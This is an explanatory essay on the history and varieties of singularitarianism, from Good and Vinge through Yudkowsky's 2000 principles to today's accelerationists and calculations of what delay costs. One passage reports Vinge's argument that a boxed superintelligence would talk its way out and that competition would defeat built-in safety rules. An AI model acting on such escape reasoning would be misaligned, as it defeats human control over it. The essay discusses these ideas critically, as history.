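# Singularitarianism: the belief that superintelligence is coming within decades and must be deliberately steered

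## What singularitarians believe and how the word got its meaning

Singularitarianism is the belief that technology will probably produce minds far more capable than human ones within a few decades, and that what people do before then can decide whether humanity gains or loses by it. The technological singularity, or simply the singularity, is the creation of greater-than-human intelligence, together with the drastic change that believers expect to follow. A superintelligence is an intellect that far surpasses the best humans in nearly every cognitive task, and most singularitarians expect the first one to be a machine. The belief developed in the 1990s among transhumanists, who hold that people should use technology to overcome biological limits such as ageing. In 2000, singularitarians wrote down a set of principles and founded an institute.

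Three claims sit inside the belief, and a good deal of confusion comes from running them together.

1. Timing: superintelligence is likely within decades.
2. Impact: its arrival would transform human life, in a way that ordinary inventions do not.
3. Steering: deliberate action before it arrives can change how it turns out.

A person can accept some of these three claims and reject others. Someone may think that a superintelligence would change everything but not expect one for three hundred years. Someone else may expect one by 2040 but think that nothing people do now will affect the outcome. The singularitarian's conclusion that people should be working on this now depends on all three claims, though the timing need not be certain. Some singularitarians argue that if the stakes are high enough, the mere possibility of a superintelligence within decades may be reason enough to act.

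A person can accept all three claims without believing that superintelligence would be a good thing. Much of the disagreement over who counts as a singularitarian is about whether the term requires that belief too.

### From von Neumann to Good

In mathematics, a singularity is a point where a function breaks down, typically by going to infinity. The word's use for human history goes back at least to John von Neumann, a founder of modern computing who died in 1957. His friend Stanislaw Ulam recalled in a memoir, *John von Neumann*, that the two had discussed the ever faster progress of technology. Von Neumann thought it gave "the appearance of approaching some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human affairs could not go on as before.

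Von Neumann was probably thinking of a great deal of normal progress, not superintelligence. Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, read the remark this way when he quoted it in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993). For Vinge, superhuman minds were the essence of the singularity. He thought that without them there would merely be a glut of technical riches.

The idea of superhuman minds has a separate origin. Alan Turing, the computing pioneer, guessed in 1951 that thinking machines would not take long to "outstrip our feeble powers" and that people should expect them to take control at some stage. According to Muehlhauser's timeline of early arguments, *AI Risk & Opportunity* (2012), the statistician I. J. Good had described a mechanism for this by 1959. The version usually quoted comes from Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1966),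 which Vinge and Muehlhauser both date to 1965.

Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any human, however clever. Since designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can. Good argued that an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow and leave human intelligence far behind. The first such machine would then be the last invention people ever need to make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

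If humans built the machine, and it is a far better designer than they are, it does seem to follow that it could improve on their work. But the definition doesn't establish how large the next improvement would be, or the one after that. The improvements could get bigger at each step or shrink until they stop, and the word "unquestionably" obscures that difference.

Good's paper already contains all three singularitarian claims in some form. He thought it more probable than not that an ultraintelligent machine would be built in the twentieth century, which did not happen. He thought such a machine would end the need for human invention. He also thought human conduct mattered, since his opening sentence reads, "The survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine." Oddly, he urged speed in that sentence but worried in the same paper about whether the machine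 would be docile. Later singularitarians split over whether to take the urgency or the worry more seriously.

### Vinge's argument

Vinge remembered first using the phrase "technological singularity" on a panel in 1982. The earliest printed use in the SF Dictionary's entry *Singularity* is his short piece for the magazine *Omni* in January 1983, which compared the coming change to the centre of a black hole. Vinge thought no writer could see past the arrival of minds greater than the writer's own, just as nobody outside a black hole can see into it. He first encountered this as a problem in his own work as a writer. He wrote that to set a story more than a century ahead and keep the world intelligible, one needed a nuclear war in between.

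His essay of 1993, written for a symposium that NASA co-sponsored, turned the nuisance into a thesis. Within thirty years, he argued, people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence, and he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030. He listed four routes:

- computers that "wake up" as superhumanly intelligent;
- large computer networks that do so together with their users;
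- links between people and computers so close that the users themselves count as superhuman;
- biological improvement of the human brain.

Every route except the biological one depends heavily on better computer hardware, and Vinge based his dates on hardware's steady improvement. He suspected that amplifying human intelligence would be much easier than building pure AI, because the hardest development problems have already been solved in humans, and he did not think pure AI was the most likely to come first. He proposed modest amplification projects, such as letting teams of people and computers enter chess tournaments. He had also hoped that this path would be safer, but by the end he was sure only that it might give people more options. One of his reviewers had pointed out that amplified individuals would make a rather sinister elite, and Vinge added that a mind built from scratch might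 be more benign than one with a "fang and talon" inheritance.

Vinge expected such an abrupt change because of an analogy with evolution. Animals adapt at about the pace of natural selection, but humans can run "what if" experiments in their heads and so solve many problems thousands of times faster. Minds that ran such experiments much faster again would be roughly as far ahead of us as we are of other animals. Vinge thought speed was the less important part of the difference, since a dog's mind running at enormous speed for a thousand years might still arrive at no human insight. He called a human-like mind on fast hardware "weakly superhuman" and a mind that is better in kind "strongly superhuman".

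The part of Vinge's essay that matters most for what singularitarians went on to believe is his claim that the singularity will happen if it can. He allowed that it might be impossible. The philosopher John Searle and the physicist Roger Penrose had argued against machine minds, and some researchers suspected that single neurons do far more computing than generally assumed, which might put the hardware of the day ten orders of magnitude short of a brain. In that case, he said, hardware progress would level off in the early 2000s and no machine would ever wake up. But if the singularity is possible, he argued, progress would continue even if all the world's governments understood the threat and were in deadly fear of it, because every advance in automation brings an economic, military or even artistic advantage. A law against such machines, he wrote, "merely assures that someone else will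 get them first".

He was no more hopeful about locking the machine up. He compared it to a person confined to a house by captors who think a million times more slowly. Over some years of the prisoner's own time, the prisoner would surely come up with helpful advice that also led to escape. He also expected strict rules built into the machine's mind to fail, because they would make it less able than a rival without them, and commercial competition would favour the more able machine.

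Vinge stops just short of fatalism. He wrote that human beings are the initiators and that even the largest avalanche starts from small things: "We have the freedom to establish initial conditions". But he admitted that it may not be clear what the right nudge is.

Vinge holds that people cannot choose whether the singularity happens but have some say in how. These two positions are only just consistent. He argues that competition would defeat bans, but in his own account it also defeats safety rules, and it's hard to see which initial conditions people could set that it would not undo. His argument shows that a ban binding only some competitors gives the others an advantage. He asserts, but does not show, that no ban could ever bind all of them. Much of the later disagreement among people who accept his claims about timing and impact is about the issues raised in these few paragraphs.

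### Three schools

By the 2000s, people used "the singularity" for many different ideas about computers and rapid growth. In 2000 Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on AI who co-founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence (later the Machine Intelligence Research Institute) that year, complained in a letter to the programmers' magazine *Dr. Dobb's Journal* about how much the word's meaning had changed. By Yudkowsky's account, it first meant a function going to infinity, then the centre of a black hole, then a breakdown in our understanding of the future, and then infinities again.

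Seven years later he sorted the talk into three schools. Yudkowsky (2007) gave each a modest core claim and a strong one.

The accelerating-change school holds that technological change feeds on itself, so people who expect the next fifty years to resemble the last fifty will underestimate how much changes. In the strong form of this view, the acceleration follows smooth curves, usually exponential, from which a careful forecaster can predict the date AI will arrive. Yudkowsky listed the inventor Ray Kurzweil among the school's advocates.

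Vinge's event-horizon school holds that all human progress so far came from human brains, so a world with better brains in it will differ in kind from any before. The strong form of this view is that you would have to be as smart as a smarter mind to know what it would do, so the future is absolutely unpredictable once such minds exist.

The intelligence-explosion school descends from Good, and Yudkowsky counted himself in it. Intelligence makes technology, so if technology can also make intelligence, the two form a feedback loop. The strong form adds that each improvement must trigger, on average, more than one further improvement of similar size, a threshold Yudkowsky borrowed from nuclear chain reactions. If each improvement triggers half of another on average, the chain that follows adds up to one extra improvement (a half, plus a quarter, plus an eighth, and so on). If the average is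 nine tenths, the chain adds up to nine. If it is over one, the sum has no limit, and the process runs until it meets a physical barrier.

The core claims of the three schools support one another, but their strong claims can't all be true. Asked what the world's computers will be doing in 2099, a strong believer in accelerating change would extend the curve of past progress and give an answer. A strong believer in the event horizon would say that no answer is possible, because minds beyond our understanding will have intervened. A strong believer in the intelligence explosion would say that the curve is far too low, because progress will speed up once the researchers themselves run at the speed of transistors. Yudkowsky disliked seeing the three schools "mashed up into Singularity paste".

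Even his own allies mixed the three schools together. Gordon Worley's *Singularitarian FAQ 1.0 (1.16)* uses all three within three paragraphs to introduce newcomers to the singularity. It describes the shrinking gaps between language, the printing press and the internet, then an AI that designs its own faster processors, and then a horizon beyond which everything is different. The second description contains a real mathematical singularity. If the first redesign takes a year, each redesign doubles the AI's speed, and each takes half as long as the one before, then infinitely many redesigns fit into two years, although no physical processor can double in speed infinitely often.

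Perhaps the best reason to distinguish the schools is that they have different implications for steering. If a smooth curve fixes the date, people can prepare for the singularity but have little influence over when it comes. If the intelligence explosion is right, the design of the first self-improving machine may determine everything that follows, so the work beforehand matters enormously. The strong event-horizon view undermines the case for steering, because if nothing can be known about what comes after the singularity, nobody can tell whether an intervention would help or harm.

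The British futurist David Wood offers a partial answer to this on his Transpolitica website. *What is the Singularity?* defines the event as a radical break in human history that AIs comprehensively more intelligent than humans would trigger. It would take at most perhaps a decade, and its outcomes are practically impossible to foresee. Wood argues that we can still know the scale of an event whose details we can't predict. If a nuclear bomb were set to explode when a radioactive atom decayed, nobody could say when it would go off, but everyone would know roughly how bad it would be. This justifies worrying in advance, but justifying a particular precaution requires some idea of whether it would help or harm, which is possible only if the strong event-horizon claim is false.

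### Who is a singularitarian?

The idea is older than the word "singularitarian", which Mark Plus coined in 1991. He belonged to the Extropians, a libertarian-leaning transhumanist movement that began in the late 1980s. He used the word to mean roughly a person who believes in the concept of a singularity, whether or not they act on that belief.

In an account preserved on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI safety researchers, Yudkowsky recalls asking Plus for "ownership of the word" when he decided to build a movement, and getting it. In *The Singularitarian Principles*, Yudkowsky (2000) then wrote that the word had covered anyone who advocated the idea that technological progress would cause a singularity, and he redefined it as "one who acts to increase the chance of a Singularity". A singularitarian now had to consider creating greater-than-human intelligence desirable and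 work toward it. Three further principles in the definition ruled out mystical and private versions, among other things. As Worley's FAQ points out, a person can therefore think that the singularity will occur without being a singularitarian.

The word was slow to become established even among Extropians. When Max More (2001), their leading philosopher, updated the movement's lexicon that December, he remarked that "singularitarian" was one of the obvious terms he had not yet added.

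Kurzweil brought the word "singularitarian" to a large public and loosened its meaning again. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), which put the singularity at around 2045, he applied it to anyone who understands the singularity and has reflected on what it means for their own life. One chapter is titled "Ich bin ein Singularitarian". A reader who thinks hard about the book and changes a diet or a pension plan may well qualify under this definition, whereas Yudkowsky would have asked what the reader was doing to bring the singularity about. *Singularitarianism*, a wiki entry on LessWrong, the online community that grew up around Yudkowsky's writing, records a still looser use, for anyone who predicts a singularity. It also records Yudkowsky's suggestion, perhaps a joke, that the original activists should rename themselves "Elder Singularitarians".

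Yudkowsky eventually wrote on his website that the word "Singularity" had picked up "all sorts of unsavory connotations" since his institute began. He advised readers to forget the word and focus on the issue of machines smarter than people.

Wood has tried to rescue the name "singularitarian." He puts it on his business card, and in Transpolitica's *The Singularitarian Stance* he sets out what he means by it. He describes artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI with as much common sense and general knowledge as any human. A singularitarian in his sense thinks that AGI is possible, could emerge within a few decades, would fundamentally change human existence, would be very hard to control once it began to emerge, and could have a dreadful or wonderful outcome. He says the time to prevent the damage is before AGI exists.

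Wood's definition is broader than Yudkowsky's definition of 2000 in two ways. First, Wood says only that AGI *could* come within decades, and adds that nobody can rule out any date in either direction, whereas Yudkowsky and Kurzweil spoke about timing with some confidence. Second, Wood does not require a singularitarian to want superintelligence, so a person who dreads it and works to prevent it could meet his definition but not Yudkowsky's. His definition, a person who expects a singularity and thinks people should act to shape it, best fits the present range of opinion because it includes people who disagree bitterly about what to do.

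That range runs to five main positions, if one includes the people who reject the whole idea.

| Position | Likely within decades? | Would transform human life? | Can action beforehand change the result? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hasten it | Yes | Yes | Yes, by bringing it sooner |
| Adapt to the trend | Yes, at a date the trend reveals | Yes | Partly: people can prepare for it and influence its uses |
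| Build it carefully first | Yes | Yes | Yes, through the design of the first system |
| Slow or ban it | Yes, or likely enough to act on | Yes | Yes, by delaying or preventing it |
| Disbelieve | No | Some grant it in principle | The question hardly arises |

Few of these people call themselves singularitarians. Yudkowsky did in 2000, and Worley did after him. Both wanted the singularity soon, though Worley also wanted it "as safely as possible", which partly aligns him with the careful builders. Those who argue for haste today more often call themselves accelerationists. Kurzweil adopted the label for the view that people should understand the trend and adapt to it. Wood also uses it, and his stance is compatible with careful building or with slowing down because it doesn't specify how fast development should go. Campaigners for a ban may fit Wood's definition, but they have little reason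 to adopt a word that many people still take as a sign of enthusiasm. The disbelievers are not singularitarians by any definition, and some of them use the word mockingly.

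## How singularitarianism differs from general transhumanism

The first singularitarians already held most of their goals for humanity as transhumanists, but they differed from other transhumanists over how those goals would be reached. Transhumanists generally hope that many technologies will remove people's biological limits over an open-ended period. Singularitarians expect the singularity to remove most of those limits at once, so they work on it before anything else.

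### A programme with no deadline

Transhumanists mostly kept predictions out of their founding documents. *The Extropian Principles* (More, 1998) sets out seven values: perpetual progress, self-transformation, practical optimism, intelligent technology, an open society, self-direction and rational thinking. More wrote that he had deliberately not specified particular beliefs, technologies or conclusions. Artificial intelligence came tenth in his list of fifteen technologies that would speed up the coming transformation. Much of the document is about how a person should live. Extropians were to work on themselves first, and to improve the rest of the world only by setting an example and spreading ideas.

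More wrote in a later essay, *The Philosophy of Transhumanism*, that transhumanism "says much about goals but nothing about specific means or schedules". He treats those who expect a singularity as one current within the movement. Other transhumanists expect technology to advance at different rates in different fields, with fast and slow periods that depend partly on economic and social conditions.

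The philosopher Nick Bostrom, who co-founded the World Transhumanist Association in 1998, took superintelligence more seriously than most. In *A History of Transhumanist Thought*, Bostrom (2005) argued that superintelligence, molecular nanotechnology (building things by placing individual atoms) or uploading (transferring a human mind to a computer) would radically transform the human condition, and that even a small chance of any of these happening soon deserved serious attention. But he added that transhumanism did not depend on them. Embryo screening, drugs for memory and mood, prosthetics and anti-ageing medicine either existed already or seemed likely within a few decades, and together they could change human life profoundly. He also reported, without taking a side, that some transhumanists thought the singularity likely while others thought that progress in AI would probably never cause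 any very sudden change. Singularitarians could hardly have left that question open, since their movement was devoted to the singularity.

Natasha Vita-More, an artist, designer and former president of More's Extropy Institute, still describes transhumanism in similarly open terms. In *Intellectual Coherence in a Complex World*, she calls it a mode of inquiry into human potential as technology expands.

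### The nine principles of 2000

Yudkowsky dated *The Singularitarian Principles* 1 January 2000. That October, during an argument on the Extropians' mailing list about which version of the Extropian Principles was better, he asked one member what she thought of his own principles. When he reread them, he noticed that they needed revision, and he revised them in April 2001. In an earlier draft, he had tried to make every principle an absolute test of who counted as a singularitarian, but he had to hedge them so heavily that most stopped being interesting. He kept four as definitions and used the other five to describe what singularitarians tended to be like.

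Yudkowsky has since declared everything he wrote in or before 2002 completely obsolete, so the Principles are good evidence of what set the early movement apart but a poor guide to his current beliefs.

The first definitional principle, Singularity, concerns what the event would be. Yudkowsky allowed for anything from economic growth fast enough to end poverty to the conversion of the planet into tiny computers. He argued that a singularitarian's choice among these should make little difference to how she divides her efforts. But he thought that in practice, imagining the Singularity changed people, because those who try to imagine a far more rational mind begin to model themselves on it.

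The principle of activism requires Singularitarians to act. By Yudkowsky's rough estimate, someone who helps when an opportunity comes along meets 25% of the requirement, someone who looks for opportunities meets 50%, and someone who plans and creates them meets 80%. Max More had also asked Extropians to take the initiative, but he let each of them decide what to work on.

The principle of ultratechnology requires that the singularity be a natural event that people bring about with technology. Yudkowsky counted pressing a button as technology and chanting a spell as magic. A singularitarian could believe that the singularity would trigger Armageddon, and even work toward it for that reason, as long as she kept the belief out of the engineering. The principle also excludes destiny, because Yudkowsky did not count an event as natural if it would happen whatever people did.

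Globalism rules out a private singularity. Suppose a woman expects the first person who uploads their mind to gain control of everything and exclude the rest of humanity, and she intends to be that person. She is trying to cause a singularity, but Yudkowsky called her a posthumanist, not a singularitarian. He compared "singularitarian" to "libertarian", which does not fit a man who wants liberty only for himself, since he could just as easily favour a dictatorship. Globalism doesn't demand altruism. A singularitarian can be in it "for the godhood" if she believes godhood is available to everyone else. She can also expect the singularity to exterminate humanity, if she accepts that it will exterminate her too. She must count it as a success if somebody else brings about the singularity first.

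Singularitarianism differs ethically from general transhumanism. As Yudkowsky remarked, a number of transhumanist ethical philosophies are selfish at their foundations. A person who wants only to extend her own life and sharpen her own mind can fully qualify as a transhumanist.

The five descriptive principles are looser:

- Apotheosis is the hope that every human being could go on growing forever, in mind and in strength of personality. Yudkowsky accepted that this might prove unattainable, for example if superintelligences have no particular reason to be fond of people.
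- Solidarity is the view that humanity faces the singularity as one species and cannot put it off forever, from which he concluded that it should come as fast as possible.
- Intelligence is a respect for intelligence that extends to minds nobody has built. Earlier generations got deep questions wrong because nobody had yet thought of the right arguments, so people today have probably got them wrong too.
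- Independence means holding the singularity as a personal goal. If every other singularitarian died in a trucking accident, the last one would carry on.
- Nonsuppression forbids singularitarians to suppress one another's technologies. Yudkowsky believed that nanotechnology would inevitably lead to a short, planet-wide war, and he still opposed banning or regulating it.

Under Solidarity, Yudkowsky took a position that few transhumanists would accept. He wrote that even if everyone knew that any superintelligence would exterminate humanity, creating one might still be a goal that all of humanity could share, because dying to create something better is less pointless than dying of old age. He made clear that he found this much less attractive than Apotheosis. More had also called humanity a transitory stage in the evolution of intelligence, but in his version people themselves make the transition.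 In Yudkowsky's worst case, superintelligence exterminates people rather than enhancing them.

### The argument about priorities

In *Singularitarian FAQ*, Worley writes that singularitarians work only on the technologies that will bring about the singularity quickly and safely. This goes further than activism, which requires them to work for the singularity but not to neglect everything else. He argues that other advances will either become moot after the singularity or can wait, because development will then be so rapid. For example, human researchers might need many decades to cure ageing, whereas a superintelligence might do it quickly or make the cure unnecessary, so work on ageing today could turn out to achieve very little.

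Two people who want longer lives equally, and agree on how promising research on ageing is, can still value that research very differently if they disagree about the odds of a singularity. Suppose the research is useful only if no singularity comes first. Someone who puts the chance of a singularity coming first at 90% would value the research at 10% of what it would otherwise be worth, while someone who puts it at 20% would value it at 80%, eight times as much.

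Worley's other beliefs lower the figure further. He reported that singularitarians' dates for the singularity all fell between the time he was writing and about 2030. Most of them agreed that if it had not happened by 2030, an existential disaster had probably prevented it. A cure for ageing wouldn't be much use after such a disaster either. On these assumptions, there is hardly any future in which research on ageing would be useful, and the advice to ignore it follows almost immediately. The assumptions were bold, though. The earliest predictions Worley reported for a rapid takeoff were for 2005 to 2010, and no takeoff happened in those years.

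The example leaves out several things, and some of them could reverse its conclusion.

The case for developing a treatment for ageing depends on the chance of a singularity before the treatment is ready, which may be far lower than the chance of a singularity at some point. Someone might be 90% sure of a singularity by 2060 but think it only 20% likely to come before the treatment. Yudkowsky put the number of deaths at 150,000 a day, which comes to about 1.1 billion over twenty years. If the treatment came twenty years before a singularity and saved even a small fraction of those people, it would have been well worth developing.

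The example also shows only how much value ageing research loses, not how much good the same person would do by working on the singularity. Suppose that one more researcher on ageing would do 1,000 units of good in a world without a singularity, and therefore 100 units in expectation if the chance of a singularity is 90%. Suppose also that a good singularity is worth a million units. If the researcher could raise the chance of a good singularity by one in a thousand, she would do 1,000 units of good in expectation and should switch. But if she could raise it by only one in a hundred thousand, she would do 10 units, a tenth of what she would do by staying in ageing research. Worley's conclusion therefore depends both on a singularity being likely and on an individual's work having a large enough effect on whether it goes well.

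Then there is the question of what kind of singularity to expect. Very fast economic growth, which Yudkowsky was willing to call a singularity, might leave ageing unsolved for a long time. This is awkward for his claim that the kind of singularity a person expects should hardly affect her efforts, because the case for postponing other work is much weaker if the singularity won't finish that work. A bad singularity won't finish it either, and Worley thought that the chances of the singularity going wrong were high at the time, though he expected them to fall as research on Friendly AI progressed. (Friendly AI was Yudkowsky's term for a superintelligence designed to be reliably good for humanity.)

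Finally, the example assumes that enhancing humans does nothing to bring about a safe singularity. Vinge thought that people with amplified intelligence might reach the singularity first. But according to James Hughes, a sociologist and a leading figure on the left of the transhumanist movement, most singularitarians doubt that enhancement could keep people in control of machine intelligence. They reason that an organic brain can be modified only so far, while computing and robotics can change exponentially (Hughes 2012, *The Politics of Transhumanism and the Techno-Millennial Imagination, 1626–2030*). If they are wrong, human enhancement would help bring about a safe singularity, and under Worley's own rule singularitarians should work on it.

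### Transhumanists who disagree

Hughes calls the singularitarians a "millennialist spinoff sect". He writes that most of them expect the singularity by 2050 but only a minority of transhumanists do, and he cites the World Transhumanist Association's survey of its members.

Hughes complains mostly about the work that singularitarians neglect. He wants new technologies to be safe and their benefits to reach everyone, and he and his allies have argued that this takes publicly funded research, health and safety regulation and universal health care. A person who thinks superintelligence will soon make such things irrelevant has little reason to campaign for them. He also thinks that belief in an unstoppable singularity fits well with libertarian politics, since it leaves governments with nothing useful to do. Hughes has a stake in this dispute. By his own account, libertarians and singularitarians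 campaigned in 2009 to take over the association's board and pushed out the left, including his own side. But his objection doesn't depend on who won the board, because the question of who gets access to enhancement still needs an answer if superintelligence is far off, or if it arrives and benefits only a few people.

Hughes also claims that most singularitarians think technological progress will produce the singularity regardless of what people do. The early documents conflict on this. Yudkowsky's definition excluded destiny, but Worley told newcomers that singularitarians regard the singularity as inevitable, which was why they should concentrate on making it safe.

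The transhumanist Lincoln Cannon objects to the stronger kind of fatalism, which holds that human choices make no difference. In *4 Reasons I Don't Identify as a Singularitarian* (2016), he argues that nobody knows this for certain, and that people may need to believe they can make a difference in order to make one. He also refuses to associate himself with indifference about whether humans have a place in the future. He finds it hard to say whether artificial superintelligence will prove more feasible than enhanced human superintelligence, but thinks that humans matter in either case. The complaint about indifference applies to the passage in which Yudkowsky contemplates extinction, but not to Apotheosis, with its hope of endless growth for every human being.

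More disagrees about the shape of the change. In 1998, he and the economist Robin Hanson disputed Vinge's claims about timing, as Hanson recalls in *Here are 15 Selected posts from the Vinge singularity discussion* (1998). In *Max More and Ray Kurzweil on the Singularity* (2002), More distinguished two senses of the word, a wall beyond which nobody can say anything useful about the future and a runaway AI that leaves humans behind. He expected neither. He expected a "surge", in which change accelerates rapidly but without a break, and different people can be at different stages of becoming posthuman at the same time. He guessed that this would happen around the middle of the century, not before 2020 and probably not after 2100.

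Max More also thought it fairly likely that people would achieve extremely long lives before superintelligence. If so, Worley's argument fails for ageing research, because the research would produce results before the singularity could make it unnecessary. This is perhaps the most direct disagreement between a leading transhumanist and the singularitarians' programme, and it is only about which technology will arrive first.

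In the same exchange, More warned against "Passive Singularitarians", who treat the singularity as a salvation that other people will deliver. He already saw a distressing number of enthusiasts for long life who apparently neither exercised nor ate well, and who were counting on medicine to cure ageing before they died. Kurzweil said he shared More's antipathy to this attitude. Yudkowsky presumably did too, since his principle of Activism excludes such people from being singularitarians. But someone who accepts only half of Worley's argument can easily fall into the same habit, believing that all other problems can wait for the singularity while not working on the singularity either.

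More has continued to treat the singularity as one possibility among several. 33rd Square's *Max More On Transhumanism And The Singularity* (2012) describes ten scenarios he had drawn up, covering five degrees of change, from technological regression to a full singularity, each in a voluntary and an authoritarian version. In 2025, he began a series of essays on the singularity in *Extropic Thoughts*, starting with "Putting Brakes on the Singularity", in which he asks whether people can keep accelerating change going and still avoid an intelligence explosion.

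### Superintelligence without enhancement

A person can also expect superintelligence and have no interest in enhancing human beings. As early as 2000, Yudkowsky wrote an aside for readers who had come to singularitarianism without first being transhumanists. Worley told frightened readers that if the technology was safe enough, they could go on living much as they already did while others were "free to transcend". Both men hoped enhancement would be available, but a singularitarian didn't have to want it for herself.

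Others wanted neither the machines nor the enhancement. In 2000 Bill Joy, co-founder and chief technologist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, published an essay in *Wired* about the dangers of genetic engineering, nanotechnology and AI. As Hughes recounts, Joy thought these technologies posed a new kind of threat because they could copy themselves, and he wanted a worldwide ban on research into them. He took the technologies as seriously as the singularitarians did but drew the opposite conclusion about whether to develop them. Yudkowsky's definition of a singularitarian plainly excludes him, though David Wood's broader one comes much closer to including him.

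Wood's version of singularitarianism doesn't include human enhancement either. His claims on Transpolitica are all about AGI, and a person could accept them all without wanting to change the human body.

### What singularitarians inherited and what they added

Most of the nine principles have transhumanist precedents. Yudkowsky traced Independence to the individualism of transhumanism and Extropianism, and Nonsuppression to transhumanist anarcho-capitalism, which would abolish the state and leave everything to markets. Max More had already written that Extropians prefer science to mysticism and technology to prayer, which is most of what Ultratechnology requires. He had also called for an indefinite lifespan and the removal of limits on self-realisation. Apotheosis mainly adds that these might arrive at the same time and for everyone. Yudkowsky's principle of Intelligence extended the transhumanists'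 respect for reason to the judgement of minds that did not yet exist.

The singularitarians added to transhumanism the expectation of a single decisive event and the demand that people work for it ahead of other improvements. They also held that everyone's fate depended on the result, which in the singularity Yudkowsky described would reach everyone at once. Transhumanists cared about other people too, and Bostrom described their agenda as making enhancement safely available to all. But enhancement can reach people one at a time, and doctors can withdraw a treatment that fails and try another.

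These additions depend more on beliefs about the future than on values. If a transhumanist comes to believe that superintelligence will probably arrive before a cure for ageing, and that her work could noticeably improve how it turns out, she has good reason to change what she works on even though her values haven't changed.

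## The view that superintelligence should come as soon as possible

There are two main arguments for building superintelligence as soon as possible. If it could end disease and ageing, then each year of delay allows deaths that it could have prevented. Waiting may also endanger humanity, because something worse could arrive first. Yudkowsky made both arguments in 2000. He gave up the view within about two years, but others have since adopted it.

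### Yudkowsky's case in 2000

Yudkowsky based his principle of Solidarity, with its call for speed, on the forecast that if humanity lasted another thousand years, somebody would eventually build an AI or enhance a brain, whatever the safeguards. He also thought that other inventions could destroy everyone in the meantime, above all in the nanotechnology war he expected. In his view, people could therefore choose only whether a superweapon or a superintelligence came first. He preferred the superintelligence, because an intelligent thing can have a conscience.

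He also thought that delay would achieve nothing, because a later generation would face the same options. In the meantime, many people then alive would die of old age. All four of his grandparents were still living, and he did not want them to die.

Finally, he argued that if governments tried to suppress a technology, the work would continue in secret, probably under rogue states or terrorists. He compared this to the atomic bomb, saying that if the Allies had refused to develop it, they might have handed victory to Hitler, or later to Stalin. He was in favour of stopping such weapons from spreading once they existed, but thought refusing to develop them was suicidal. He also feared that restrictions would spread, so that a law on nanotechnology safety would soon become a law against AI and everything else he hoped for.

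The argument about superweapons depends on an accurate forecast. Yudkowsky treated nanotechnology as a deadline that AI research had to beat, but more than 25 years later nobody has built the weapons he had in mind. Other weapons could make superintelligence just as urgent, but that depends on how likely they are, and he gave no figure. The argument about suppression is also incomplete, because a ban that drives research underground may still gain time if the secret projects are smaller and slower than the open ones they replace.

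Yudkowsky himself acknowledged a large puzzle. If every intelligent species eventually creates a superintelligence, some earlier species should have filled the universe by now, but the skies look empty. He could not think of any outcome, good or bad, that was consistent with that.

### Accelerationists today

Effective accelerationism, or e/acc, formed on social media in 2022, largely through the posts of Guillaume Verdon, a physicist who wrote as "Beff Jezos". The name is a parody of effective altruism, a movement that had made the dangers of AI one of its main causes. Verdon and his allies argue that life and markets both tend to capture and use more and more energy, and that people should assist this process by expanding intelligence as fast as they can. They do not insist that the intelligence be human, or even biological. They generally trust competition between many developers more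 than control by any authority.

Even if physics favours whatever uses the most energy, the result won't necessarily be good for anyone, since destructive processes such as forest fires also use energy quickly. The accelerationist claim about competition is stronger, but it needs evidence about how developers and governments behave, not thermodynamics.

The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen (2023) makes a more familiar argument in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*. He begins with how slow progress was for most of history. People were foragers for the first 290,000 of humanity's 300,000 years, and farming did not speed progress up much. TechRadar's *Quote of the day by Netscape founder Marc Andreessen* records his claim that AI could prevent many common causes of death, from car crashes to pandemics to friendly fire in war. He concludes that "any deceleration of AI will cost lives", and he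 calls it a form of murder when people die because the AI that would have saved them was blocked. A critic in 404 Media's *Marc Andreessen manifesto says AI regulation is a form of murder* accused him of attacking a straw man, since most reasonable people like technology in general.

Andreessen's examples don't require superintelligence. Software that prevents car crashes can be quite narrow, and a government could leave it alone while slowing work on the most capable general systems. He is probably right that slowing all AI would lead to some deaths, but he counts only the deaths that AI would prevent. If withholding a technology that saves people is a form of murder, then releasing one that kills them is presumably no better, and choosing between the two requires comparing how many people would die in each case.

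### What a year's delay costs

Suppose that a superintelligence is ready to launch today, and that another year of work would make it safer. At 150,000 deaths a day, about 55 million people will die during that year, or about 0.67% of a world population of 8.2 billion. Counting only people now alive, the delay therefore saves more lives than it loses if it cuts the chance of extinction by more than about 0.67 percentage points. A cut of one point would save 82 million people in expectation, while a cut of half a point would save 41 million, fewer than would die during the delay.

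The lower the initial risk, the larger the share of it that a year's work must remove to justify the delay. If the risk is 20%, the work needs to remove only about a thirtieth of it, but if the risk is 2%, it must remove a third. If the risk is below 0.67%, no amount of progress could justify waiting a year.

The calculation's main assumption is that superintelligence would end all those deaths at once. But it would first have to develop treatments, and people would have to test them and deliver them to billions of patients. The time this takes matters less than how many deaths superintelligence would eventually prevent, because a year's delay would push the whole process back by a year and so still add a year of deaths at the end. If superintelligence could prevent only half of the deaths, the threshold would fall to about 0.33 points.

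The calculation also treats every death as an equal loss, which is reasonable only if superintelligence would give everyone an extremely long life. If it gave each person just twenty more years, someone who died during the delay would lose those twenty years. In an extinction, the average person would lose about sixty: the roughly forty they already had left, plus the extra twenty. The threshold would then be about 0.22 points.

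Other dangers raise the reduction in AI risk needed to justify a delay. If there were a 0.5% chance each year that a superweapon would kill everyone, and a superintelligence could prevent this, a year's delay would have to cut the risk from AI by about 1.2 percentage points to be worthwhile. Nanotechnology, which Yudkowsky feared, would count as one of these dangers. The calculation also assumes that delay makes AI safer, which depends on what people do with the time.

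### Bostrom's patient

Bostrom (2026) develops this kind of calculation at length in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, using a figure of 170,000 deaths a day. He compares AI development to risky surgery for a patient with severe heart disease who will die before long without it, rather than to Russian roulette, as critics of AI development often do. He adopts a person-affecting stance, counting only the interests of people who already exist.

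In his simplest model, people either launch superintelligence now or never do. Without it, they have an average of 40 years left. If they launch it and survive, medicine keeps everyone's risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07% a year, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If the chance that the launch kills everyone is x, launching gives people more expected years of life whenever (1 − x) × 1,400 is greater than 40, which is true for any x below about 97%.

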